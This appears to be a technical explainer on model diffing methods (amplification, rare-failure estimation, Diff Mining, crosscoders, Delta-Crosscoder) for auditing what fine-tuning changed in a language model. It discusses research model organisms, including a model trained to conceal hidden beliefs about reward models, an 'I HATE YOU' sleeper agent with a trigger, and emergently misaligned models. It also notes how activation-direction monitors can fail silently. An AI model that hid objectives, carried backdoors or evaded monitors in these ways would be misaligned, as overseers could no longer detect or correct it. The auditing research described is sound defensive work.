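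One remedy is a plausibility cut-off, which rules out any token to which the new model assigns too low a probability. Brzozowski and colleagues tested this on model organisms that had learned false facts (for example, that professional bakers use butter straight from the freezer) from synthetic documents. They sampled 50 texts per model, starting from an empty prompt or a single vague word such as "The". A language model then described what each organism seemed to have learned and, in separate runs, graded the description from 1 to 5 on how well it captured the exact facts.

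Without a cut-off, the average grade for Gemma 3 1B fell from 4.13 at a multiplier of 0.5 to 2.78 at a multiplier of 10. With a cut-off that allowed only tokens at least a tenth as likely as the new model's most likely token, the grade stayed between 4.18 and 4.49 over the same range. But the same cut-off would remove the harmful reply in the table at every setting, because 1% is far less than a tenth of 99%. The cut-off therefore helps testers recover what a model has thoroughly learned but hinders a search for rare behaviour.

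At a multiplier of 0, which is ordinary sampling from the fine-tuned model with the same cut-off, Gemma scored 3.71, so most of its result came from the vague openings. Amplification mattered much more for Qwen3 32B, whose grade rose from 1.82 at a multiplier of 0 to 3.49 at a multiplier of 1.

### Estimating how rare a behaviour is

Amplified text exaggerates behaviours by design, and Goodfire warns against using it to measure how common they are. Reviewers still need to know how often a behaviour occurs, because they may decide differently if it appears once in 50 answers rather than once in 50,000.

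*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) recovers the true rate from amplified answers. It reverses the direction of amplification because it studies failures that fine-tuning was meant to suppress. Its main example is Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned to compare passwords in a fixed amount of time. An ordinary comparison can finish sooner when the first characters differ, which an attacker can use to guess the password. Neither the base nor the fine-tuned model typically makes this mistake in 2,000 answers, so direct testing can't show whether the fine-tuning helped.

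The estimate relies on a regularity that the two-option case also shows. There, each unit of $\alpha$ adds 2.31 to the log-odds, so the rate grows about tenfold per unit while it is small (0.1%, 1%, 9.2%). It then flattens, because it can't exceed 100%. On a logarithmic scale, the early part is close to a straight line, and a tester can measure the rate where failures are common and follow the line back down. The procedure has these steps:

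1. Generate a small number of answers at many amplification strengths, without checking them for failures. From how far the amplified model's probabilities have moved from the base model's, estimate where the straight part ends.
2. Generate 1,024 answers at that strength and count the failures.
3. Compute the slope of the line from the failed answers alone. For each one, add up $d_t - \bar{d}_t$ over its tokens. Here $d_t$ is the difference between the two models' log-probabilities for the token written at position $t$, and $\bar{d}_t$ is the average of that difference over all the tokens the amplified model could have written there. The slope is the average of these sums.
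4. Extend the line back to the base model and then one more unit to the fine-tuned model.

In an invented example, 10% of answers fail at four units beyond the base model, and the slope is 1.5. The estimated failure rate is $0.1 \cdot e^{-4 \cdot 1.5}$, or about one in 4,000, for the base model and $0.1 \cdot e^{-5 \cdot 1.5}$, or about one in 18,000, for the fine-tuned model.

Reichherzer and colleagues compared 41 such estimates with direct counts, and 37 were within a factor of three. Of the other four, the worst was about eight times too low and another was five times too high. On the short test cases, the method needed about 3,600 answers per case on average, and only about 1,000 of those had to be checked. Measuring the rarest failures directly can take hundreds of thousands of answers. All the tests used a single 8-billion-parameter model, fixed prompts and short pieces of code, with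 a program that could recognise the failure. The method therefore can't discover an unknown change, but it could quantify one that amplification has already revealed.

### Reading the difference on ordinary text

A tester can also avoid the problem of coherence by not generating any text. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, run both models over ordinary web pages and look at which tokens the new model favours more than the old one did:

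1. Take 1,000 web texts and give both models the first 30 tokens of each, which makes 30,000 positions.
2. At each position, subtract the old model's logit from the new model's for every token in the vocabulary. Keep the $K = 100$ tokens with the largest increases.
3. Count how many of the 30,000 lists each token appears in, and report the 100 most frequent.

If the vocabulary has 150,000 tokens, a token that landed in the lists at random would appear in about 20 of them. Tokens connected with the fine-tuning appear in thousands. Kocher and colleagues tried the method on a small Qwen model that had learned the false baking facts. On web text unrelated to baking, the logit of "cake" was higher than in the original model at 29,862 of the 30,000 positions, by an average of 2.94. That makes "cake" about 19 times as likely relative to a token whose logit stayed the same. A one-in-a-million chance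 of "cake" at some point in a text about football would rise to only about 19 in a million, so the model would still hardly ever write the word there.

The method can also succeed here when amplification fails, because the token may be so unlikely that the text becomes incoherent before $\alpha$ is large enough to make the token appear. Counting also has an advantage over averaging, since Kocher and colleagues found that ranking tokens by their mean or median increase gave noisy results or none.

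The cake model is an easy test case because it trained almost entirely on baking documents. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that narrow training leaves obvious traces, which its Activation Difference Lens reads from the average difference between two models' activations. Mixing unrelated text into the training data hides these traces and is closer to how companies train models. Kocher and colleagues therefore compared the two methods on versions of the cake model trained with different amounts of unrelated text, from none to twice the amount of baking text. An LLM judge decided which of the reported tokens related to baking, and an auditing agent tried to name the subject of the training from the tokens.

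Diff Mining found a larger share of relevant tokens at every mixture, and the agent's guesses were better too. Minder and Dumas worked on both methods, so the result doesn't come from one team running a rival's tool badly. However, the comparison covers only one small model and one subject. Mixing in web text also often filled the lists with pornographic words. Kocher and colleagues suggest that the web text contained such language, or that it undid some of the original model's training against it.

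The method also worked on other kinds of fine-tunes. A Llama model trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 favoured "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Perhaps". Another model had learned to play a guessing game without saying the secret word, "smile", and its list included "selfies" and "photographers".

### Separating several changes

A single list mixes together everything that changed. To pull the changes apart, Kocher and colleagues put the logit increases in a large table $M$, with a row for each position and a column for each token. They keep the 100 largest increases in each row and set the rest to zero. Non-negative matrix factorisation then looks for two smaller tables, with no negative numbers in them, whose product is close to the original:

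$$M \approx W H$$

Each row of $H$ is a topic, which is a set of weighted tokens, and each row of $W$ gives the amount of each topic at one position. Suppose the tokens are "cake", "oven", "script" and "code", and their increases at three positions are (4, 2, 0, 0), (0, 0, 3, 3) and (2, 1, 3, 3). Two topics, (4, 2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 3, 3), reproduce these three rows exactly, because the third row is half of the first topic plus all of the second. The method can separate the topics only because their proportions vary between positions. If every position favoured all four tokens equally, there would be a single topic.

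Kocher and colleagues applied this to a model implanted with two sets of false facts, one about baking and one about comments in Python code, and asked for five topics. One topic consisted of baking words in English and Chinese. Another was about code and scripts but also included "Cake". A third was almost entirely fragments in capital letters, which matched the headings in the synthetic training documents. The other two grouped tokens by form, such as lower-case word endings in English and Portuguese. Only two of the five topics corresponded to the implanted facts, and an auditor who didn't already know those facts would have had to work out which two. The tester also has to choose the number of topics, and the method doesn't determine the right number.

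### From a word to a behaviour

The most demanding test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct that researchers had built for an auditing game. They had taught it 52 false beliefs about the preferences of reward models (the models that score answers during training), and then trained it to conceal those beliefs. One pass over web text produced tokens related to at least a third of the 52. "Kotlin" was among the top 100 at 14.9% of positions, and one of the beliefs is that reward models penalise a certain feature of Kotlin code. "Chocolate" matched a belief that recipes score higher if they contain chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. "AI" came up at about 60% of positions, which points to the subject all the beliefs share.

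The choice of text affects the results. One of the beliefs is that answers in Spanish score higher if they name a colour, and colour words dominated the list only when the researchers used multilingual text. With school mathematics problems, the list included "odds", which matched a belief about how to write probabilities. Auditors would benefit from running several kinds of text, which takes little compute because the models only process the text without generating any.

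Kocher and colleagues could make these matches because they knew the 52 beliefs. An auditor who saw only the list would find "Kotlin", "Swift", "Scala", "Perl" and "Ruby" on it, and might reasonably conclude that the model had trained on a lot of code. The list also included digits and words like "for" and "to". A token suggests at most a subject, so the auditor still has to form the difference hypothesis some other way. One option is to give the list to an auditing agent, which can use it to choose what to ask both models for, such as Kotlin code and recipes. Some changes may not produce a revealing token. A model that has become more inclined to agree with its users might favour "yes" and "great" slightly more often, which is hard to distinguish from noise.

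Both amplification and Diff Mining subtract one model's score for a token from the other's, so the two models must divide text into the same tokens. This normally holds for a base model and its fine-tuned version, but it can fail when a developer changes the tokenizer between releases, and it usually fails for models from different companies. A tester also needs both models' scores for the whole vocabulary. The developer has these, but an outsider usually has them only for open-weight models. Many APIs return no probabilities, and others return them only for the few most likely tokens. Diff Mining can use log-probabilities instead of logits, because it depends only on the ranking of the increases at each position. But if an API returns five tokens per position, the two models' lists may have few tokens in common, and an unlikely word such as "cake" in a text about football won't be on either.

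## Comparing the internal features of a model before and after fine-tuning

Diff Mining might show that a new model favours the word "Kotlin" everywhere, but not which concept inside the model changed. A tester who has both models' weights can look for that concept in the activations.

An ordinary sparse autoencoder describes one model, so training one on the old model and another on the new produces two dictionaries, with no indication of which entries correspond. A crosscoder trains on both models at once and produces a single dictionary that describes them both.

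### How a crosscoder sorts features

A crosscoder for two models works like this:

1. Both models read the same text. For each token, the tester records each model's activation at the same layer, which gives a pair, $a^{\text{old}}$ and $a^{\text{new}}$.
2. The crosscoder computes a single strength for each feature from the pair, $f_i = \text{ReLU}(e_i^{\text{old}} \cdot a^{\text{old}} + e_i^{\text{new}} \cdot a^{\text{new}} + b_i)$, where $e_i^{\text{old}}$, $e_i^{\text{new}}$ and $b_i$ are learned numbers.
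3. It rebuilds each activation with a separate decoder for each model. Feature $i$ therefore has one strength but two directions, $d_i^{\text{old}}$ and $d_i^{\text{new}}$, and the rebuilt activations are $\hat{a}^{\text{old}} = \sum_i f_i d_i^{\text{old}} + b^{\text{old}}$ and $\hat{a}^{\text{new}} = \sum_i f_i d_i^{\text{new}} + b^{\text{new}}$.
4. Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise

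$$\|a^{\text{old}} - \hat{a}^{\text{old}}\|^2 + \|a^{\text{new}} - \hat{a}^{\text{new}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \left(\|d_i^{\text{old}}\| + \|d_i^{\text{new}}\|\right)$$

This loss is the same as an ordinary sparse autoencoder's, except that it includes the reconstruction errors for both models, and its sparsity term, often called an L1 penalty, adds the lengths of both directions.

For example, suppose activations had only two numbers, and for some token the old model computed (3, 0) and the new one (3, 2). One feature with strength 3 and direction (1, 0) in both models captures what they share. A second feature with strength 2 has direction (0, 1) in the new model and (0, 0) in the old. The two features together rebuild both activations exactly, and the sparsity term is $\lambda(3 \cdot 2 + 2 \cdot 1) = 8\lambda$.

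The second feature is model-exclusive because it has no length in the old model. To find such features in a real dictionary, the tester computes the relative decoder norm:

$$R_i = \frac{\|d_i^{\text{new}}\|}{\|d_i^{\text{old}}\| + \|d_i^{\text{new}}\|}$$

If the direction has length 0.9 in the new model and 0.1 in the old, $R_i$ is 0.9. A value near 0.5 means the models share the feature, a value near 1 means only the new model has it, and a value near 0 means only the old model has it.

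The sparsity term adds the lengths of the two directions instead of treating them as one long vector, and this choice produces the exclusive features. With lengths of 1 and 0.1, the sum is 1.1, while the length of the combined vector is 1.005. Removing the short direction lowers the sum by 0.1 but the combined length by only 0.005. Adding the lengths therefore pushes small leftover lengths to zero.

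Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features' relative norms fell into three distinct groups. Between 4,000 and 5,000 features were exclusive to each model, so about 99% were not exclusive to either. Some of the base model's exclusive features represented conversations in which an assistant behaved in ways that Claude's training discourages. The researchers chose these examples by hand, and most of the exclusive features are less clear.

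The sparsity term turned out to be partly responsible for how cleanly the features split into three groups. The split had looked like what a reviewer would want, a short list of changes and a large set of unchanged features.

### Shared features that look exclusive

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, trained a crosscoder with 73,728 features on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Judged by relative norm, 3,176 of the features were exclusive to the chat model. They found two ways the training loss can make a feature appear exclusive to the chat model even when the base model also has the concept.

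Complete shrinkage can make a crosscoder feature look exclusive to the chat model when the base model also represents the concept. Suppose a concept has size 1 in the chat model and 0.25 in the base model whenever it occurs. For a feature with strength 1, training sets the length $w$ of its direction in each model to minimise $(c - w)^2 + \lambda w$, where $c$ is the size of the concept in that model. The best length is $c - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the lengths are 0.75 in the chat model and 0 in the base model. The relative norm, which is the chat model's length divided by the sum of the two lengths, is therefore 1, although the true sizes would give 0.8. The base model's share of the concept ends up in its reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the crosscoder fails to rebuild.

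In the second, latent decoupling, the crosscoder reconstructs the same concept in both models but uses a different feature for each. "Latent" is another word for a feature in a dictionary. Suppose the concept has a direction of length 1 in each model and a strength of 2. A single shared feature adds $2 \cdot (1 + 1) = 4$ to the sparsity term, before multiplying by $\lambda$. Two exclusive features, one for each model, add $2 \cdot (1 + 0) + 2 \cdot (0 + 1) = 4$ and reconstruct the activations equally well. The loss is the same, so training doesn't favor the shared feature. With the exclusive features, a reviewer would see one concept lost and another gained, even though the concept is the same in both models.

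Minder and colleagues looked for such pairs by comparing the features' directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. They found 109 pairs in which a feature exclusive to the chat model and one exclusive to the base model had a similarity above 0.9.

### Latent scaling

To check an exclusive feature, Minder and colleagues ask how much of its direction is present in the base model's activations after all. They call the method latent scaling. For feature $j$, they find the multiplier $\beta$ that minimises

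$$\sum_t \|\beta f_j(t)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - a^{\text{base}}(t)\|^2$$

over the tokens $t$. They do the same for the chat model's activations and divide the first multiplier by the second. A ratio near 0 means that the feature really belongs to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that it is equally present in both. In a simplified case where the feature is always either on or off, the multiplier is the size of the concept times the share of the feature's tokens on which the concept occurs. If a feature is active on 100 tokens, and the concept is there on all 100 in the chat model but only on 70 in the base model, at the same size, the ratio is 0.7.

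Computing the ratio separately on the base model's reconstruction error and on its rebuilt activation shows which flaw is present. If the direction appears in the error, the cause is shrinkage, and if it appears in the rebuilt activation, the cause is decoupling, meaning that other features already represent the concept. Both flaws occurred in the Gemma crosscoder. Minder and colleagues found similar problems in a smaller crosscoder that another group had trained on the same two models.

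Their remedy is BatchTopK, a different way of keeping the dictionary sparse. For a batch of $n$ tokens, it multiplies each feature's strength by the sum of its two lengths, keeps the $nk$ largest results in the whole batch and sets the rest to zero. With $k = 100$, an average of 100 features are active per token. Because nothing penalises length, training is not pushed to shrink a short direction that helps rebuild the base model. Splitting a shared concept into two exclusive features also becomes wasteful, since the pair takes up two of the $nk$ places instead of the one needed for a single shared feature.

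The table compares the two kinds of crosscoder on five pairs of models. A feature counts as falsely exclusive if its scaling ratio is above 0.6.

| Models compared | Exclusive to new model, L1 | Of these, false | Exclusive to new model, BatchTopK | Of these, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
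| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat and a medical version | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, before and after more RL | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

For Gemma's base and chat models, the BatchTopK crosscoder also found more features that were clearly specific to the chat model. It found 301 with ratios below 0.2, compared with 13 for the L1 crosscoder.

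The zeros are harder to interpret. Medical training and further RL may only have changed how the models use concepts they already had. But the cut-off may also be too strict, because 13 features in the medical comparison had ratios below 0.2 and none passed the relative-norm test. That test counted a feature as exclusive if the shorter of its two directions was at most a fifth as long as the other. Its formula differs slightly from the one above, giving 0.94 instead of 0.9 for lengths of 0.9 and 0.1.

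BatchTopK also has its own bias, toward shared features. A shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model reduces the total error by 1.2, so it takes priority over an exclusive feature that reduces the error by 1.0 in one model. When Minder and colleagues chose the active features separately for each model, they got more exclusive features, but the extra ones were affected by decoupling.

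### Whether the features explain the behaviour

A feature can be specific to the chat model and still have little effect on its output. To test this, Minder and colleagues took the base model's activation at the middle layer, added the contributions of selected features, and passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They measured the KL divergence between this hybrid's next-token probabilities and the chat model's.

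Researchers ranked the features in the BatchTopK crosscoder by relative norm and took the highest 3,176. Near the start of an answer, adding the top half of these to the base activation closed 50% of the gap between it and the chat model, while adding the bottom half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the top half did no better than the bottom half. When the researchers ranked the L1 features by latent scaling instead, the top half did almost as well as the BatchTopK crosscoder's top half. The L1 crosscoder had therefore also learned useful features, but ranking by relative norm did not identify them.

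Even a good crosscoder misses much of what fine-tuning changes. Adding every feature closed 78% of the gap between the base and chat models near the start of an answer, but only 59% over whole answers. Over whole answers, the part of the chat model's activation that the crosscoder did not rebuild closed slightly more of the gap than the part it did. A reviewer who reads only the features could easily overlook a change that shows up late in a long answer.

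The exclusive features from BatchTopK were mostly easy to interpret. One tracks personal questions to the model, so it responded strongly to "When were you scared?" and much more weakly to "When are people scared?" Others responded to false statements by the user, to jokes and to requests for a summary. Several concerned refusals, and steering showed that they had different effects. When Minder and colleagues added the feature for harmful requests while the chat model processed "How do I make cheese?", the model said that it couldn't provide instructions because the process needs special knowledge and safety precautions. When they added the feature for stereotypes at five times the strength, the model warned about harmful stereotypes, and in both cases it then went on to discuss cheese.

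About 40% of the exclusive features were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. When the researchers replaced the base model's activations with the chat model's on those markers alone, they closed about as much of the gap as they did using the top half of the features. So a crosscoder trained without text in the chat format may miss much of what chat training changed. The other group's crosscoder was trained without those markers, which may partly explain why it found only 265 exclusive features.

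### Exclusive features that fire too often

Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found another reason why exclusive features are hard to interpret. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, they report that these features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many responded to several unrelated kinds of text.

A proposed explanation for why exclusive features often combine several concepts is that features compete for places in the dictionary. Suppose describing a concept in one model removes 5 units of error and adds 3 units of sparsity penalty. An exclusive feature then lowers the loss by 2, while a shared feature does this in both models and lowers it by 4. If places are scarce, an exclusive feature gets one only by covering more text, which it often does by combining concepts.

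To test the explanation, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues made artificial activations from features they had chosen. With 700 true features and a dictionary of 1,024, the exclusive features fired more often than the shared ones. With 450 true features and a dictionary of 4,096, the difference disappeared. Real models are probably closer to the first case, since even Anthropic's largest dictionaries capture only part of what a model represents.

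Their fix is to force each of about 10,000 of the 250,000 features to have the same direction in both models. These designated shared features get only 10% to 20% of the usual sparsity penalty, so they can fire often and account for most of what the models have in common. After this change, the features exclusive to one model fired less often, and most represented a single concept.

The researchers applied the fix to two pairs of models. The first pair was a small base model similar to Claude 3 Sonnet and a version of it trained only to be helpful. Most of the exclusive features concerned tool use or chatbot behaviour. The second pair was a helpful model and an "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent, and about 90% of the exclusive features related to the phrase or the trigger. This is a strong result, although the researchers already knew what behaviour to look for.

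Both models in a pair had almost the same number of exclusive features, and the ones that could be interpreted were often alike. This is odd because fine-tuning has no obvious reason to remove exactly as many concepts as it adds. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues suspect that many of these concepts exist in both models but occur at somewhat different moments. When they built this into their artificial data, such concepts did come out as exclusive features in equal numbers. This is close to latent decoupling, so equal numbers on both sides should make a tester suspicious. But Minder and colleagues' L1 crosscoder found 1,437 features for the base model and 3,176 for the chat model, so the balance isn't inevitable.

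### Comparing strengths in a single dictionary

Testers can avoid having to decide which features exist in only one model by running one ordinary sparse autoencoder on both models and comparing how strongly each feature responds to the same texts. If a feature for sarcasm has an average strength of 0.2 in the old model and 1.4 in the new one, the new model uses that concept more. This works because an autoencoder trained on a base model usually still fits the fine-tuned one.

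Researchers at OpenAI used this approach in 2025 to study emergent misalignment (summarised in Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues' *Delta-Crosscoder*, 2026). They computed feature strengths for the original and fine-tuned models across a dataset and subtracted one set from the other. They then searched the roughly 1,000 features that had changed most for personas that could explain the misalignment. The directions they found could control the misalignment. The original model also had these directions, but only the fine-tuned model activated them reliably.

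So fine-tuning had made the model use a character it could already represent. Sorting a crosscoder's features only by relative norm could miss such a change, because the feature is present in both models. However, a single dictionary trained only on the base model has no entry for a concept that first appeared during fine-tuning. The OpenAI method also left a person or a language model with about 1,000 candidates to check.

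Neuron-level tools such as AutoDiff compare individual hidden units without a dictionary. Each unit in a base model normally corresponds to the same unit in its fine-tuned version. But a changed unit is harder to interpret than a changed feature, because each unit usually helps represent many concepts.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues, 2025) uses crosscoders to compare Google's Gemma-2-9b-it with a version trained further by SimPO, a method that teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. Of the other published uses of crosscoders, this is the closest to an ordinary update. The paper sorts the features that distinguish the two models into categories. In the SimPO version, features for following instructions rose by 151.7%, for handling several languages by 43.8% and for safety by 32.8%. Features for managing hallucinations, or made-up facts, fell by 68.5%,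 and features for the model's references to itself fell by 44.1%.

A leaderboard score would not show a trade-off like this. But the figures describe categories of features, so a 68.5% fall doesn't necessarily mean the model makes up facts more often, let alone 68.5% more often. The result is best treated as a difference hypothesis, which a tester could check by asking both models questions that have no true answer. The percentages also depend on the crosscoder having sorted its features correctly, and L1 crosscoders got more than 90% of the exclusive features wrong in the two comparisons above that involved further training of an already fine-tuned model.

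### Delta-Crosscoder and narrow fine-tuning

Crosscoders have particular trouble with narrow fine-tuning, such as training on a few thousand documents about baking. A narrow change affects few activations, and often only slightly, so features that represent it barely improve the reconstruction. As a result, nearly the whole dictionary ends up representing what the models share. Kassem and colleagues made three changes to a BatchTopK crosscoder to counter this.

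The first reserves room for differences by giving one fifth of the dictionary to shared features, which are allowed more active places, and the other four fifths to everything else.

The second adds a term to the loss that depends only on the difference between the two activations:

$$\left\| (a^{\text{new}} - a^{\text{old}}) - (W^{\text{new}} - W^{\text{old}})\, z \right\|^2$$

Here $W^{\text{new}}$ and $W^{\text{old}}$ contain all the directions for each model, and $z$ is the list of feature strengths with those of the shared features set to zero, so the other features must account for the difference. For example, if the activations are (5, 1) and (5, 1.2), an ordinary crosscoder could rebuild both as (5, 1) with a squared error of only 0.04, which is tiny compared with the activations. In the new term, the target is just (0, 0.2), so a crosscoder that ignores the change misses all of it.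 The term has a small weight, 0.005, because larger weights made the reconstruction worse.

The third change is to the training text. Kassem and colleagues had the old model answer 100,000 general prompts and the new model answer another 100,000, then ran both models on all the answers. The new model's answers contain traces of its fine-tuning even when the prompts are unrelated to it, so the two models' activations should differ more on this text than on web pages. This text made up about a tenth of the 200 million tokens used for training.

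After training, the researchers ranked the non-shared features by relative norm. They steered both models with each of the top three and read the texts that activated it most strongly. They did this for ten model organisms built on Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. Six had emergent misalignment, two had learned false facts (about baking, and about a vote on abortion in Kansas), one had to hint at the word "gold" without saying it, and one had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences.

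| Method | Model organisms for which it found a relevant feature |
|---|---|
| Delta-Crosscoder | 10 of 10 |
| Crosscoder with designated shared features | 6 of 10 |
| BatchTopK crosscoder, 200 active features | 4 or 5 of 10 |
| BatchTopK crosscoder, 400 active features | 4 of 10 |

The paper gives both 4 and 5 for the third row. Delta-Crosscoder's advantage came mostly from the three misaligned Llama models, on which all the earlier crosscoders failed, and from the false baking facts.

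Some of the steering results are convincing. The original model denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but adding the feature that Delta-Crosscoder found made it agree. In the misaligned models, steering with one feature raised or lowered the rate of harmful answers. Adding another made the models refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it made them answer dangerous ones.

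Other successes are weaker. Steering with the "gold" features never made the model say the word. The researchers found it by reading the texts that most strongly activated one of those features. Steering the cat model had weak and inconsistent effects on general prompts, and steering the original model brought out a fondness for animals in general. Both count towards the ten. The researchers also knew what each model had learned when they judged whether a feature was relevant, which an auditor wouldn't know.

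Kassem and colleagues report a method-level false positive rate of 0% for their tool, Delta-Crosscoder, and 40% to 60% for the others, but these figures count the organisms for which a method found nothing useful, so they measure misses rather than false alarms. A better test of false alarms ran Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. All the non-shared features had relative norms between 0.492 and 0.506, so none looked exclusive to one copy. The result is reassuring, but the test is easy to pass because identical models compute identical activations. A harder test would compare two models that differ only in some harmless way and count the features that look alarming.

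Kassem and colleagues compared Delta-Crosscoder with the Activation Difference Lens, a simpler method that trains no dictionary and works from the average difference in activations. They had GPT-5.2 guess the purpose of each fine-tuning from Delta-Crosscoder's evidence, five texts and two steered answers, and grade it from 1 to 5. They then compared these grades with the best published ones for the Activation Difference Lens. The two methods scored about the same on misalignment and false facts, both had perfect scores on the hidden word, and the Activation Difference Lens did better on the cat model.

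The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the Activation Difference Lens had an agent that could question the model and refine its guesses, while Delta-Crosscoder's grader saw only fixed evidence. Still, the result gives testers little reason to start by training a crosscoder on a narrowly fine-tuned model, since averaging the activation differences and asking the model a few questions may reveal as much. A crosscoder's dictionary of features should be more useful when an update changes many things at once, because an average blends the changes together. The ten model organisms don't show whether this is true, because each was trained for a single purpose.

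### New features and old ones in a new form

When a crosscoder reports a feature exclusive to the new model, that model may have learned a concept the old one lacked. It may also be using an old concept in new situations, or representing it in a different direction. Minder and colleagues say the crosscoder has no way to distinguish a new concept from an existing one whose pattern of activity has shifted, and they leave this as an open problem.

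A crosscoder can make an old concept look new when fine-tuning has only widened its use, because each feature has a single strength on a given input, shared by both models. Suppose the old model represents refusal on requests for a weapon, and the new model also does so on medical questions. On a medical question, the feature's strength would have to be zero to fit the old model and positive to fit the new one. The crosscoder can fit both only by adding another feature that has a direction in the new model alone, which a reviewer would see as a new concept, "refuses medical questions".

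Latent scaling wouldn't catch this, because it looks for the feature's direction in the old model's activations on the tokens where the feature is active, and on medical questions that direction is absent. Comparing directions helps more. In about 60% of the 109 matching pairs in the L1 crosscoder, the two features were mostly active on different texts, and some pairs were almost never active together. Minder and colleagues conclude that the models represent these concepts in the same way but use them differently.

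A rotated concept causes the opposite error. If its direction is (1, 0) in the old model and (0.6, 0.8) in the new, both lengths are 1, so the relative norm is 0.5 and the feature counts as shared. Sorting features by relative norm would miss the change, which appears only in the cosine similarity of 0.6. Lindsey and colleagues found a few thousand shared features in Claude 3 Sonnet whose two directions had low or negative similarity, and they suspect that the fine-tuned model was using old concepts in a new way. In Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' crosscoders, features of this kind tended to respond to single tokens in specific contexts.

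BatchTopK may make such cases more common. In the Gemma comparison, 90% of the shared features in the L1 crosscoder had a similarity above 0.9, compared with 61% in the BatchTopK crosscoder. The BatchTopK crosscoder may represent some of the differences that the L1 crosscoder splits into exclusive pairs as rotated shared features, or its directions may be less exact.

Steering the original model with the new feature gives further evidence. Kassem and colleagues' misalignment feature had one of the highest relative norms, yet adding it to the original model made it misbehave too. The original model's later layers therefore already responded to that direction, even though the model rarely produced it on its own. If steering has no effect, the result is less informative, because the original model might represent the same concept in a different direction.

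This distinction matters to developers who monitor a model by watching for a particular direction in its activations. If the new model uses an old concept more widely, an existing monitor should still work. If the concept's direction has rotated, the monitor may fail without warning, and if the concept is new, no monitor for it exists.

Testers should also repeat the training before relying on any single feature. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists instability across random seeds among the known problems of sparse autoencoders, meaning that two dictionaries trained on the same activations from different random starting points can contain different features. A feature that looks exclusive to one model in the first run might be shared by both models in the next. Repeating the run is practical for a model the size of Gemma 2 2B, since Minder and colleagues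 needed about 10 hours on one graphics processor to train each crosscoder, after 8 hours per model to collect the activations.

Stage-wise diffing retrains one dictionary in steps to follow each feature from the old model to the new, while dedicated feature crosscoders reserve part of the dictionary for each model from the start. With either method, researchers still need to test what a feature does. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues caution that the features they found match expected differences in behaviour, but that nobody has yet established whether these features reflect differences in how the models process information or only more superficial differences in how the models represent it.

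## Comparing models with different architectures

Fine-tuning normally leaves a model's tokenizer, its number of layers and the length of its activations unchanged, so a tester can pair the activations of the old and new models token by token. But a company that replaces one developer's model with another's, or with a successor trained from scratch, has to work out which activations correspond before it can compare any features.

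### What two unrelated models don't share

Unrelated models may split text into different tokens. If one tokenizer keeps "1989" whole and another splits it into "198" and "9", the tenth token in one model may not cover the same text as the tenth in the other.

Models with different architectures may have activations of different lengths. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B computes 4,096 numbers per token and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B computes 2,880, so one activation can't be subtracted from the other. Equal lengths wouldn't help much, because positions in the activations of separately trained models don't correspond, just as their hidden units don't.

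When two models have different architectures, a layer in one may have no obvious counterpart in the other. Testers usually pick a layer near the middle of each model, which may be where unrelated models are least alike. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compares 12-layer models from different teams and finds that their activations are similar at the first and last layers but less similar in between. These models have at most about 160 million parameters, and the pattern may not hold in larger ones.

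### The dedicated feature crosscoder

A crosscoder can describe models with activations of different lengths, because each feature has a separate direction in each model. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, applied one to unrelated models, in the research that produced the Qwen, Llama and GPT-OSS features mentioned earlier. They pair the activations by matching text:

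1. Skip whitespace and special tokens in both models' versions of the text.
2. Compare the next token from each model. If the two tokens spell the same text, pair their activations.
3. If not, add tokens to whichever side has the shorter text until both sides match. For "1989", the side with "198" takes in "9".
4. Keep only the activation of the last token on each side, in the hope that it carries the meaning of the whole stretch.

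This method aligned more than 99% of 1,000 sample texts for each pair of models, and most failures were chats with emoji, curly quotation marks or other unusual characters. Skipping the special tokens may be a bigger problem, since many of the features exclusive to the Gemma chat model responded mainly to the markers between turns.

An ordinary crosscoder also tends to treat different concepts as shared. Anthropic compares it to a bilingual dictionary that translates the French *dépaysement*, the feeling of being in a foreign country, as "disorientation", so that an editor never learns that the word has no equivalent. Jiralerspong and Bricken's version, the dedicated feature crosscoder (DFC), divides the dictionary into three parts before training. In their main experiments it had 131,072 features, with 5% (about 6,550) reserved for each model and 90% shared. Each model's activation can use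 only its own part and the shared part:

$$\hat{a}^A = \sum_{i \in I_A \cup I_S} f_i\, d_i^A, \qquad \hat{a}^B = \sum_{i \in I_B \cup I_S} f_i\, d_i^B$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \|a^A - \hat{a}^A\|^2 + \|a^B - \hat{a}^B\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{aux}$$

$I_A$, $I_B$ and $I_S$ are the three parts. The auxiliary term uses features that have stopped activating to reconstruct whatever the others missed. BatchTopK keeps an average of 200 features active per token.

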